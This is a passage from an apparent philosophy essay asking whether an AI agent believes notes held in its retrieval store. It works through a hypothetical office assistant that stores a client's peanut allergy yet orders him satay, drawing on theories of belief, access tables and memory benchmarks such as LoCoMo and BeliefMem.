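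Schwitzgebel's account is better suited to mixed cases. He compares beliefs to character traits. To be hot-tempered is just to match well enough a profile that includes getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool off. The belief that there is beer in the fridge has a profile too. It includes behavioural dispositions, such as offering a beer to a thirsty guest; cognitive ones, such as concluding that there is beer in the house; and phenomenal ones (tendencies to have certain conscious experiences), such as feeling surprised when the fridge turns out to be empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. It is more appropriate to say that people have the belief the more of these dispositions they have and the more central those are.

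People can also have an excuse for not showing a disposition. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not offer it because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel has no strict rule for telling good excuses from bad ones, but he suggests that an excused failure is limited to special circumstances, while an unexcused one is a sign that the person will depart from the profile in other situations too.

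Dana, the human assistant, has a fairly good excuse because she forgot about the allergy only once and remembered it after a hint. The office agent has a worse excuse because, given the same request and notes, it would order satay again tomorrow, and it might make the same mistake on other food orders that don't mention allergies. It would be odd to defend the agent by treating the search as an outside obstacle that kept the note from the model, much as the bomb keeps Joe quiet. The note can be the agent's belief only if the store is part of the agent, and it's hard to see why the store would be part of the agent but the search of it would not.

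Schwitzgebel thinks that many people are in between believing something and not believing it. One of his examples is how he gradually forgot the phone number at his old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, later he needed a prompt, and eventually he might only be able to pick it out from several choices. He also notes that people can often confirm a fact when asked about it, yet fail to act on it without a cue. The assistant is in much the same position with the peanut note.

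Another of Schwitzgebel's cases bears more closely on what the assistant believes between retrievals. Geraldine sincerely denies to a friend that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she suspects him when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel holds that she has the same mixed dispositions all day, even at work with her mind on a client's account, rather than a belief that changes with the situation. Once someone has described those dispositions, he thinks, there is no further fact about what she really believes. By this standard, the assistant is in between believing and not believing throughout the weeks when nobody mentions Ortiz. Whether to say that it "believes" in the allergy then depends on what the speaker needs to convey. Saying so would be fine if a colleague were about to ask about allergies, but dangerous if the colleague were about to order lunch.

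If the assistant has no conscious experiences, it lacks the phenomenal dispositions, and Schwitzgebel would count it as at best an in-between case of believing anything, even facts it never fails to use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires consciousness. They argue that if advanced aliens made contact, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. This dispute applies equally to all the assistant's notes, so it can't explain why the peanut note is a worse candidate for a belief than the note about Thursday's lunch.

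### Interpretivism and quasi-belief

Interpretivists explain belief in terms of how an observer could interpret an agent's behaviour. Daniel Dennett holds that a system is a believer if one can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, he adds that treating the system this way must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Donald Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes. Neither view requires any particular internal structure.

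An interpreter hears the office assistant say that Ortiz is allergic to peanuts, then sees it order him satay. This could be rational if the assistant thinks that satay has no peanuts in it, or doesn't mind if Ortiz falls ill. But suppose it says that satay usually comes with peanut sauce, and chooses another dish whenever someone mentions the allergy in the order. Then neither "it believes he is allergic" nor "it doesn't" predicts both its answers and its orders. The interpreter would do better to find out which notes the search will return, which means treating the assistant as an artefact. Dennett could still call it a believer in general, because ascribing belief does predict both what it says and what it does for many of its other notes.

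In *Representation and Agency*, Shea discusses what it takes for an AI system to be an agent. He says that accounts based on patterns of behaviour require an agent's representations to cohere to some extent, while accounts based on real internal representations do not. This helps explain why the case for counting the note as a belief is stronger under representationalism. A sentence can be in a store however inconsistently the agent behaves, but someone interpreting the agent can judge only from its behaviour.

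According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argue that if we are justified in saying that a model answered a question, we are also justified in ascribing to it the beliefs and intentions that make answering a coherent act. If so, the assistant has a belief about Ortiz when it answers "peanuts". But the note is in its context window by then, so the answer is not evidence that it had the belief the day before.

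People will want to talk about what machines believe long before anyone settles whether machines are conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, therefore proposes the term "belief*" for a state that has the behavioural side of belief and carries no commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes* something if it

- consistently says so when asked;
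- often says things in line with it when it is relevant to another topic;
- rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- keeps doing all this until new evidence comes in.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that current models were too inconsistent to meet these conditions in general, although they probably did well enough on common knowledge such as the capital of France. A store can make a model more consistent by giving it the same sentence to read each time. The assistant does well on direct questions about Ortiz but fails to mention the allergy when it is relevant to something else.

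Schwitzgebel also imagines a nursing robot. People will find it natural to say the robot knows where the pills are if it rolls straight to the right drawer, but not if it has to search the room. When someone asks about allergies, the assistant is like the robot that goes straight to the drawer, but when someone orders satay, it is like a robot that never looks for the pills because nobody has mentioned them.

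David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" serves a similar purpose. An agent has a quasi-belief if an interpreter could make sense of its behaviour by ascribing the belief to it, whether or not the state is a real belief. The term lets people discuss what an agent is likely to do without first agreeing on whether it has a mind. But it doesn't help with unretrieved notes, because we still have to decide whether the assistant quasi-believed that Ortiz was allergic when it ordered the satay.

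### A standing belief or a readiness to form one

Dana had a standing belief about Ortiz's allergy, while the temporary worker was only disposed to form one. Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) draws this distinction, which is easy to miss because both states can produce a quick and correct answer. A woman who has never considered whether the solar system has fewer than 400 planets will say at once that it does. She may have formed this belief only when asked, by inferring it from her belief that there are eight. If so, before she was asked she had a standing belief that there are eight planets and only a disposition to believe that there are fewer than 400.

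The peanut note looks more like the belief that there are eight planets. The assistant doesn't work out the allergy from other facts, and without the note it would have no answer.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give an argument that supports this side. Their character Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. When asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and can't produce it. Elga and Rayo challenge the view that Jack has no belief on the subject until he hears the right question. They ask what in his earlier state of mind made the answer come so easily. If the reply is "nothing", the view leaves his memories out of his mind. In the assistant's case, the note explains why the answer comes so easily, so if the store is part of the assistant,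 something about the assistant concerned Ortiz's allergy before the note was retrieved.

The case for a mere disposition to believe is that the model seems to form the belief on the basis of evidence when the note arrives. It processes the note like any other text. If someone inserted "Ortiz is allergic to sesame" among the retrieved notes, in the same format, the model would treat it the same way, even though that sentence had never been in the store. Unlike Dana, the model has to read the sentence afresh, and it might reject it this time, for example because another note contradicts it.

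The better description depends largely on whether the believer is the model alone or the whole system. The model alone is better described as having a disposition to believe, because saving the note left it unchanged. The argument for a standing belief applies to the whole system, which changed in March and has stayed changed. But the satay order is a problem for that argument too. The order doesn't bring the note to the model, so in that situation the assistant isn't even disposed to form the belief.

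For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which some customers care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller stocks it or prints it on demand. Someone who only wants to predict the assistant's behavior can take the same attitude, but still needs to know which requests will bring out the information.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo propose to describe an agent with an access table, which lists what information the agent can use in each kind of situation. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, a situation in which the agent must choose what to say or do, with the information immediately available to it there. They compare this with phone books. In the early 1980s, hackers prized reverse phone books, which were sorted by number instead of by name. These contained the same listings as ordinary ones, but a hacker with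 only a number could quickly find the name.

For the office assistant, with its six notes and a search that returns three of them, the table begins like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information available from the store |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether Ortiz has any allergies | Ortiz is allergic to peanuts; Chen is allergic to shellfish; Ortiz prefers to meet over lunch |
| Someone orders satay for the lunch with Ortiz | The lunch is on Thursday at 12:30; the satay place delivers before noon; lunch orders go on the catering account |

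If the assistant searched for Ortiz's dietary requirements before every food order, the second row of the table would be different, even with the same notes in the store. The table therefore depends on both the notes and the retrieval policy.

Access tables can also be used with decision theory. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single state of mind by a family of probability assignments, one for each condition. The rational choice in a condition is the action with the highest expected utility according to that condition's probabilities. For an action a in condition c,

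EU(a) = Σ P_c(s) · U(a, s)

Here s ranges over the ways things might be, P_c(s) is the probability of s in condition c, and U(a, s) is the value of doing a if s is the case. Suppose satay is worth 10 if Ortiz has no peanut allergy and −300 if he has one, and a plain noodle dish is worth 6 either way. When placing the order, the assistant has no information about Ortiz's diet, so it might assume a 1% chance of an allergy. Satay then scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 300 = 6.9 and beats the noodles. With the note in view, the assistant might put the chance at 95%, and satay would score −284.5. The assistant chooses reasonably given the information it has in view, and with the same desires it would have chosen the noodles if the search had returned the note.

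Elga and Rayo prefer to ascribe a belief to an agent when its table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with having that belief, a rule of thumb based on Schwitzgebel's account. The assistant's table predicts good answers about Ortiz and bad lunch orders, so the assistant is a borderline case by this rule too. Elga and Rayo also consider, and reject, a definition on which an agent believes whatever is available to it in at least one row.

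### Is "believes it for some purposes" an evasion?

One could sum up the table by saying that the assistant believes in the allergy for the purpose of answering questions but not for ordering food. This may seem to avoid the question, since a belief that is good only for answering questions seems to be little more than an ability to answer them. Talk of belief is useful largely because beliefs carry over from one situation to another. If Dana's manager hears her say that Ortiz can't eat peanuts, he will expect her to order Ortiz a lunch without them, and he won't test her on each kind of errand first.

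Elga and Rayo reply with a good example. A witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but describes a fat man with no beard when she works with a police artist. Saying that she is confused, or that she believes both things, would not distinguish her from a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes bearded ones, and the police need to know which witness is which.

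The same is true of assistants. A second assistant might never order peanuts for Ortiz, because its notes on lunch orders list safe dishes for him, but tell a paramedic that it has no record of any allergy. Saying that both assistants half believe in the allergy would hide that the first could harm him when it orders lunch, while the second could harm him in an emergency.

"For some purposes" can therefore be a real answer if someone can say in advance which purposes. Elga and Rayo want the table's rows to be fine enough to capture how the agent behaves but coarse enough to be systematic. Similarity search may make this difficult, because "Order satay for the lunch with Ortiz" misses the note while "Order Ortiz something he can safely eat" might find it. A developer could test this with a hundred wordings of each kind of request. If the search nearly always found the note for questions about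 diet and nearly always missed it for food orders, "for some purposes" would be informative. If the results changed with every small change of wording, the table would do little more than record past searches, and "believes it for some purposes" would mean only that the search sometimes works.

Elga and Rayo's tables belong to a tradition that treats the mind as divided into separate bodies of belief, or fragments. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes failing to see that a chess move would lead to an easy checkmate. He attributes this to a problem of access rather than ignorance, but he calls the picture of separate fragments a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which looks at how a mind processes its representations. The processing approach seems to describe the assistant better, because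 the assistant's store is a single list with no separate sections for questions and orders. Elga and Rayo can accept this, because they intend their tables to be neutral about the mechanism.

### Does the model have the right inner workings?

The discussion so far has assumed that the model can believe what it reads. In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, a reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Bradley (2025) argues that both the behaviour of language agents and the way they are built raise doubts about whether they have the kinds of mental states that matter for wellbeing. The peanut note somewhat supports the doubt about behaviour, since an agent that states a danger and then ignores it doesn't act much like it believes what it said.

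Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine now known as Blockhead can be used to support the doubt about how agents are built. Blockhead holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of possible exchanges and giving the reply it finds there. Suppose Blockhead replaced the assistant's model and everything else stayed the same. The note about Ortiz would still be true or false, its presence in the window would still change the reply, and people could still predict the assistant's behaviour from its notes. The note would seem to meet Fodor's conditions, at least as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply them. Yet few people would say that a machine that only looks things up believes anything.

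One reply is that language models don't work like Blockhead. Millière and Buckner point out that models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. There is also evidence that models use what they represent. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. Later research suggests that the model relies on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb rather than one consistent method. That makes it a less impressive reasoner than it first seemed, but still quite unlike Blockhead.

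A model could represent a fact without believing it, so Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein see strong reasons to think that models have representations but consider it debatable whether these amount to full beliefs, particularly because a model's output can change with the wording of a prompt.

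Beliefs have also proved difficult to detect directly. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes, small classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of statements like those in their training set. They had probably learned to detect something that often goes along with truth, such as being the kind of simple, affirmative sentence found on Wikipedia.

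Anyone can read a stored note without a probe, which avoids part of this problem, but the note's wording doesn't show that the model believes it. Better probes might one day show that the assistant believes in the allergy while the peanut note is in its context window. They could not show that it believed this during the weeks when the note went unread, because the model may have processed nothing related to Ortiz in that time. Research on models can therefore help Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer Bradley about the notes that an agent reads. For unread notes, they also have to show that a sentence can function as a belief while it sits in the store, and the peanut note has only some of a belief's functions.

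## Must a belief be able to combine with the agent's other beliefs?

Beliefs combine to produce further beliefs. If Dana has in mind both that Ortiz is allergic to peanuts and that satay comes with peanut sauce, she will conclude that he shouldn't have the satay. Some philosophers treat this capacity of a state to combine with an agent's other beliefs, called inferential integration, as a mark of belief. The peanut note doesn't combine with anything while it sits in the store, which might be reason enough to say the assistant doesn't believe it.

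### Information that a mind uses but does not believe

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, discusses states that help produce a person's beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. He calls them subdoxastic. His main example is grammar. After seeing a few samples, people with no training can tell whether a new sentence is grammatical, but they can't say how they know. They presumably have information about the rules of their language stored in their heads. Stich thinks they obviously don't believe those rules, and he asks what makes this obvious.

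Stich distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states, such as stored rules of grammar, by access and integration. People can usually report what they believe when asked, but they can't report the rules of their grammar. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that with suitable additional beliefs almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that he is mistaken if she also believes that English has the rule, but not if her brain merely uses the rule to process sentences. Stich says only that subdoxastic states are largely isolated, because the stored rule does lead to some beliefs, such as beliefs about which sentences are grammatical.

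They are isolated in the other direction too. To judge depth, the visual system registers small differences between the images in the two eyes. A person could come to believe that such a difference exists by reading an instrument or trusting an expert. But probably no belief could lead by inference to the visual system's own record of that difference.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a similar test from Martin Davies. He says tacit knowledge of grammar differs from ordinary knowledge because people have no conscious access to it, have only a tacit grasp of the concepts in it, and can't combine it with the other things they know.

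### Encapsulation and the generality constraint

Jerry Fodor's term "informational encapsulation" describes a related kind of isolation. A mental process is encapsulated if it can't draw on most of what the person believes. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Stich is concerned with the opposite direction, whether a stored state can contribute to reasoning elsewhere in the mind.

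*The Generality of Particular Thought* describes Gareth Evans's generality constraint as the claim that anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, that *b* is F, and so on, within a reasonable range. For example, anyone who can think that Ortiz is allergic to peanuts can also think that Ortiz is late and that Chen is allergic to peanuts. The paper argues against Evans's strong version of the claim and for a weaker one.

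If the assistant can think at all, it should satisfy either version easily, since the model can use "Ortiz", "Chen" and "allergic" in any combination. But this doesn't help decide whether the peanut note is a belief, because the temporary worker could also have the thought that Ortiz is allergic to peanuts, even though he had never opened the folder.

### The argument against unread notes

Someone could use these ideas to argue that a note in the store isn't a belief. On this argument, a belief must be able to combine with the agent's other beliefs, but a note in the store is encapsulated. It can't combine with anything, because a language agent draws conclusions only when the model processes the text in its window.

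The illusion isn't a good comparison. Measuring the lines doesn't make them look equal, but the assistant will choose another dish as soon as someone mentions the allergy. It can use the information when choosing lunch, but hasn't received it.

The comparison with grammar has a similar problem. Asking a speaker questions never brings a rule of grammar into their reasoning in a form they can use. But the note is in plain English, and once it is in the window, the model can use it to reject the satay, question a birthday cake or draft a warning to a caterer. So the note is cut off because the model lacks access to it, not because of its format. Information can also get into the store in many ways. The assistant might write a note because someone told it something, because it read a form, or because it inferred something from other notes, as the characters in Smallville did.

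The vectors are the closest thing in the store to Stich's states, because they help determine what the model receives but the model can't use them as premises.

Another of Stich's examples is more like the note. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked, so lack of access doesn't clearly rule out a belief. Stich still thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind something she already believed.

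He bases this on integration. If one of the men also believed that the girl's earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph, he would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features were larger unless he first became aware that her pupils were too. Likewise, the assistant knows that satay contains peanuts but doesn't conclude that Ortiz should avoid it unless the note is in its context window.

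But a woman who isn't thinking of her mother's maiden name can't draw conclusions from it either. Many situations would bring the name to mind without a direct question, and that seems to be what matters. If she met a stranger with that surname, she might wonder whether they were related. Similarly, for the peanut note to count as a belief, ordering lunch would have to lead the assistant to retrieve it without being asked.

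### Human memory is also inactive until recall

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given time. In the model of memory he takes from psychology, short-term memory holds about six items, such as random words, for less than half a minute unless the person repeats them. Everything else is in long-term memory, where a belief can't influence action or serve as a premise until the person recalls it. A model's context window holds far more than six words, but its relation to a retrieval store is otherwise much like that of short-term memory to long-term memory.

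Cherniak describes a man called Smith who wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty, so he holds a lit match near the opening and looks in. Smith believes that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die. Cherniak suggests that Smith stores the fact about gasoline in memory under ways to start a fire, and the match under ways to see in the dark. Smith is looking for light, so the fact about gasoline doesn't come to mind.

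One could say instead that Smith briefly stopped believing that flames ignite gasoline. Cherniak replies that people fail to act on their beliefs so often that, on this view, they would constantly be changing their minds back and forth. He thinks it makes more sense to say that Smith kept the belief but failed to recall it. The assistant's defenders can make the same argument about the peanut note, since it would be odd for the assistant to gain a belief whenever someone asked about allergies and lose it whenever someone ordered lunch.

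If a belief had to combine with others without first being recalled, people would have hardly any beliefs. Cherniak notes that, on some theories of memory, the mind merges new information with old after learning it and before recalling it. Long-term memory is then not completely inactive, but he says it still does far less than short-term memory. Systems such as A-MEM do something comparable with the information in their stores.

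Cherniak holds active beliefs to a higher standard. We can understand how someone might prove that *a* = *b* on one page and that *b* = *c* on another, and later wonder whether *a* = *c*. If he had both results in mind and still couldn't see that *a* = *c*, we would doubt that he had understood them. By the same reasoning, ordering the satay with the peanut note in view would be much stronger evidence against belief than ordering it with the note out of view.

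### Two notes that must meet

The assistant has so far relied on its weights for the fact that satay contains peanuts. Suppose the model's training left this out, and the assistant's only source is a second note, "Satay sauce contains peanuts", which it copied from a menu. It then has to retrieve both notes to recognize the danger. The table shows what a hypothetical search might return.

| Request | Retrieves the allergy note | Retrieves the sauce note |
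|---|---|---|
| Does Ortiz have any allergies? | Yes | No |
| What is in satay sauce? | No | Yes |
| Order satay for the lunch with Ortiz | No | Yes |
| Is satay safe for Ortiz? | Yes | Yes |

The search returns the allergy note for two of the four requests and the sauce note for three, but it returns both for only one. In general, if P(A) and P(B) are the shares of requests that retrieve each note, the share that retrieves both can be anywhere in this range:

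P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

(If the left side is negative, the minimum is zero.) Here the minimum is 0.50 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.25, which is the assistant's actual rate. If a search found each of two notes half the time, it might find them together half the time or never. Testing an agent on one note at a time therefore shows very little about whether it can combine them.

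There are at least two ways to improve the assistant without changing either note. One is to let it search again after reading that satay sauce contains peanuts. The model could then search for "Ortiz peanuts" and find the allergy note. People do something similar when one memory reminds them of another.

The other option is to combine the notes in advance. When the assistant saves the sauce note, the scaffold could retrieve related notes and ask the model whether anything follows from all of them together. The model might then write "Ortiz should not have satay". A search for the lunch order would very likely find this new note because it mentions both Ortiz and satay.

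### Questions that need several stored facts

LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations of up to 35 sessions, includes a test of this kind. Its multi-hop questions require facts from several sessions, while its single-hop questions require a fact from only one. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses LoCoMo to compare the paper's own system, BeliefMem, with six others. Answers are scored mainly by F1, which measures their word overlap with a reference answer and is 100 for a perfect match.

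The table gives F1 scores for four of the systems with two OpenAI models. MemGPT is an early design that moves text between the context window and outside storage.

| System | GPT-4o-mini, single-hop | GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop | GPT-4o, single-hop | GPT-4o, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | 41.0 | 26.7 | 60.2 | 30.4 |
| A-MEM | 40.7 | 27.1 | 47.0 | 31.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.9 | 36.8 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
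| BeliefMem | 48.4 | 40.5 | 51.8 | 41.2 |

All four systems did worse on multi-hop questions. With GPT-4o, MemGPT had the best single-hop score and the worst multi-hop score, so a system that is good at finding one fact may be poor at combining several.

The scores don't show how much of the drop comes from retrieval. The model may also have reasoned badly about facts it did retrieve, and an answer that draws on several sessions may be harder to match word for word. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may reason better. On the other hand, the questions in LoCoMo indicate what the system should look for, unlike a lunch order.

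### Rival conclusions and corrections

BeliefMem stores competing conclusions instead of choosing one. Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. Most systems would store "the service failed", and the agent would avoid the service and never find out that it was working again. BeliefMem might also store "the service is limiting requests". It gives each conclusion a score between 0 and 1, and when the scaffold retrieves the topic, it shows the model the conclusions with their scores.

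New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports a stored conclusion, BeliefMem raises its score *p* according to the strength of the evidence, Δ:

new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

Suppose the peanut allergy has a score of 0.8 and someone mentions it again, with an evidence strength of 0.5. The score rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The formula treats every mention as independent evidence, so one person could give a rumour a high score by repeating it often enough.

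If Ortiz's office then reports that a test found no allergy, BeliefMem adds the new conclusion, perhaps at 0.85, and cuts the old one to 0.25. The two scores add up to 1.1, but the probabilities of two contradictory conclusions can't total more than 1. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores aren't calibrated probabilities. They are a language model's estimates of the strength of the evidence, and the system uses them for ranking and updating.

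The BeliefMem paper tested corrections on 102 cases selected from ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household tasks. In each case, a wrong conclusion ranked high in the store and the right one was not retrieved. Each case then went through ten updates, each based on either correct or misleading observations, chosen at random. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a version that kept only one conclusion, after an average of 4.75 updates. However, the test measured rankings in the store, not whether the agent then acted differently.

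Liao and colleagues also tested how much the rival conclusions matter. When they kept only the likeliest conclusion on each topic, BeliefMem's average F1 on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini fell from 42.4 to 22.6. When they kept all the conclusions but hid the scores from the model, it fell to 28.5. But Mem0, which doesn't store rival conclusions either, averaged 35.2 with the same model. The version of BeliefMem without rival conclusions must therefore have had other weaknesses, so storing uncertainty probably helps less than these drops suggest.

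BeliefMem updates only the conclusions on the topic that a new observation concerns. If the assistant had already written "Ortiz should not have satay", that note would stay the same after news of the negative test, and Ortiz would keep going without satay. It would be more dangerous if the assistant had written that satay is fine for Ortiz before anyone knew about the allergy, because that note would also stay the same after the allergy was discovered.

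People also fail to revise related beliefs when they change their minds. Cherniak criticises W. V. Quine for describing beliefs as a web in which changing one leads to adjustments in the others, because real people often miss the connections. But a person who recalls both the old conclusion and the new fact has a chance to notice the conflict, and so does a model with both notes in its context window.

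### A record of what happened and a belief about what is likely

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they can consult an explicit estimate of what they haven't seen. Their agents had to find and use objects in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments. The agents could query software the researchers had written to track where each object might be.

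In ALFWorld, the software starts by treating every place the game could have put an object as equally likely. If an egg could be in any of five places, each gets a probability of 20%. When the agent looks in the fridge and on the countertop and finds no egg, the software rules out those two places and gives the other three about 33% each.

For comparison, a memory-only version kept the same record of what the agent had seen, but if the agent asked about an egg it hadn't found, the software returned only a message that nobody had observed it yet. The researchers ran both versions with a Llama model and a Qwen model. The record helped in some cases, but the version with an explicit belief consistently did better. Kumar and colleagues conclude that memory of past observations can't explain the gains.

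That conclusion seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that the gains came from combining the same information more effectively. The belief version also had information from the rules of the game about where objects could start out, which the memory-only version lacked. A further experiment has a similar limitation. The researchers made some starting places much more likely than others and told one group of agents the probabilities, while another group got only a list of possible places in random order. Both groups did about equally well in the end, but the agents with the probabilities finished sooner, which isn't surprising because they had more information.

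The researchers' code, not the language model, ruled out the empty places. So, as with Khan and Lipizzi's alert checker, the agent did this itself only if the code is part of the agent.

One episode comes close to a conflict between outside information and what a model learned in training. An agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, but the game started with the egg already there. Without access to the belief, the agent searched the fridge, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of moves. With access, it got a list of possible places, tried the more sensible ones, asked again and found the egg. Its training probably made the garbage can seem an unlikely place to look. The list kept the garbage can among the options without removing that expectation.

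### How much integration is enough?

Since no one's beliefs are fully integrated, the requirement has to be a matter of degree. Cherniak's minimum is that recall must bring up relevant beliefs more often than chance would. Otherwise the supposed believer's actions would have no sensible relation to its beliefs. For two particular notes, this minimum is very easy to meet. If a store has 100 notes and the scaffold picks five at random, the chance of getting both is (5 × 4)/(100 × 99), or about 0.2%. A search that found both notes 5% of the time would do so about 25 times as often as chance would, but it would still be too unreliable to use for Ortiz's lunch.

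Cherniak's account of how memory should be organised is more useful. Searching everything takes too long, so a mind has to group its beliefs, and any grouping will make it miss some connections. If there are too many small groups, the beliefs become disconnected. The right groups depend on what the agent wants, because facts should be retrieved together if they jointly settle something that matters to it. Similarity search tends to group one allergy with another, which helps with answering questions about allergies but not with ordering lunch.

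A developer could measure integration with tasks that each depend on two stored facts, running every task once with the facts in the store and once with both already in the context window. If the agent succeeded 45% of the time from the store and 90% of the time with the facts in the window, it would be achieving half of what its model could do with them. Comparing the two rates would also separate failures to access the facts from failures to reason with them, which the LoCoMo scores can't do.

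No theory specifies how well a state must combine with an agent's other beliefs to count as a belief, but the requirement can't be perfect integration. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, which responds in part to Stich's work on integration, argues that even the states people express in words are imperfectly integrated. Smith can have an occasional lapse and still believe that flames ignite gasoline, provided that he usually keeps matches away from it.

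A reasonable requirement is that a belief should usually combine with the agent's other beliefs when the agent's goals make that useful. The peanut note fails this requirement for lunch orders, but the assistant could meet it with the same notes if it routinely checked what was in a dish and then searched for anyone at the lunch who couldn't eat it.

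## Is knowing where to find a fact the same as knowing it?

If the office assistant knew that its store might list allergies, it would have a reason to search for them before ordering lunch. That would be knowledge about the store rather than about Ortiz, and people usually distinguish the two. For example, someone can say "I don't know his number, but it's in the phone book" without contradicting herself.

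Dana knows that Ortiz, a client, is allergic to peanuts. The temporary worker at the next desk doesn't, but a colleague has told him that the folders in the cabinet list every client's dietary needs, so he knows he could find out from Ortiz's folder. A visitor who has never heard of the folders could also find the fact by opening drawers, but she doesn't know that it is there. If someone asks them to order satay for Ortiz, the temporary worker, unlike the visitor, has a reason to open the folder first.

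An agent can be in any of these positions. If the peanut note is in its context window, the model can use the fact as Dana does. If the model can read in its instructions that clients' dietary needs are in diets.md, it is like the temporary worker. If it has only a search tool, or if the scaffold does the searching, it is more like the visitor.

On most theories, knowledge requires belief, so any reason to doubt that the assistant believes its unread note is also a reason to doubt that it knows what the note says. A large store raises another problem. Suppose the company connects the assistant to a searchable index of a million pages of old contracts, manuals and invoices, one of which gives the warranty period of the office freezer. The assistant would find that page if someone asked about the warranty, but few people would say that it already knew the answer. Yet the peanut note is also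 text outside the model, and the assistant retrieves it with the same kind of search.

### The explosion of knowledge

Philosophers raised this question about people with phones before anyone asked it about agents. Pedersen and Bjerring, in *All the (Many, Many) Things We Know*, combine the extended mind with reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief that a reliable process forms or sustains. If Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs and most of its entries are true, the notebook reliably sustains those beliefs, and Otto knows every true entry in it.

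Pedersen and Bjerring's main character, Lone, spends a month pasting facts from encyclopedias, news reports and journals into a searchable document on her laptop. She consciously accepts each fact as she pastes it, and afterwards she trusts the document and uses it constantly. On this argument, she knows all the world's capitals after ten minutes' work, and by the end of the month she also knows the final tables of Europe's football leagues for 24 seasons and the first 10,000 prime numbers. Pedersen and Bjerring call this "restricted omniscience". If conscious acceptance isn't necessary, people can reach it without any work, and Lulu, who has a few trusted reference sites on her phone, knows far more than Lone.

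Ludwig's *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014) describes Laura, who checks Wikipedia on her phone as automatically as other people consult their memories. He argues that if Otto's notebook holds beliefs, then Laura has millions of them, including beliefs about the birth dates of politicians and the coordinates of villages. By much the same reasoning, if each of the million pages contains 20 true statements, the office assistant would know 20 million new things a moment after someone gave it the password.

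Opponents of the extended mind can treat this result as a refutation. Ludwig thinks it may be less absurd than it sounds, if it covers only simple facts. Other philosophers have looked for a limit that would count Otto's notebook as part of his mind but not Wikipedia.

### Could cost, trust or routine use set a limit?

Some facts take too long to look up to count as beliefs. Wikipedia's article on Charles Darwin mentions a post he took up at a geological society in 1838, but Laura would have to scroll through a long article to find it, so Ludwig agrees that she doesn't already believe it. This doesn't rule out Darwin's birth date, which is in the first sentence, or millions of similar facts in the first sentences of other articles. For an agent, which facts are too hard to reach would depend on the developer's settings. Retrieval software usually cuts documents into short passages and returns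 the ones that match, which would make the 1838 post about as easy to find as the birth date. It would be odd if an agent gained beliefs because someone had cut its documents into smaller pieces.

Requiring trust doesn't exclude much either. Laura trusts Wikipedia more than her own memory for the population of a city, and she is right to. In *Extended knowledge overextended?*, Pedersen and Bjerring examine a stricter version that Carter and Kallestrup suggest for knowledge. In this version, people must also accept that the source exists, and perhaps that it is reliable. Carter and Kallestrup's example is Mr. Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implanted a device that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Most philosophers say he has true beliefs but no knowledge.

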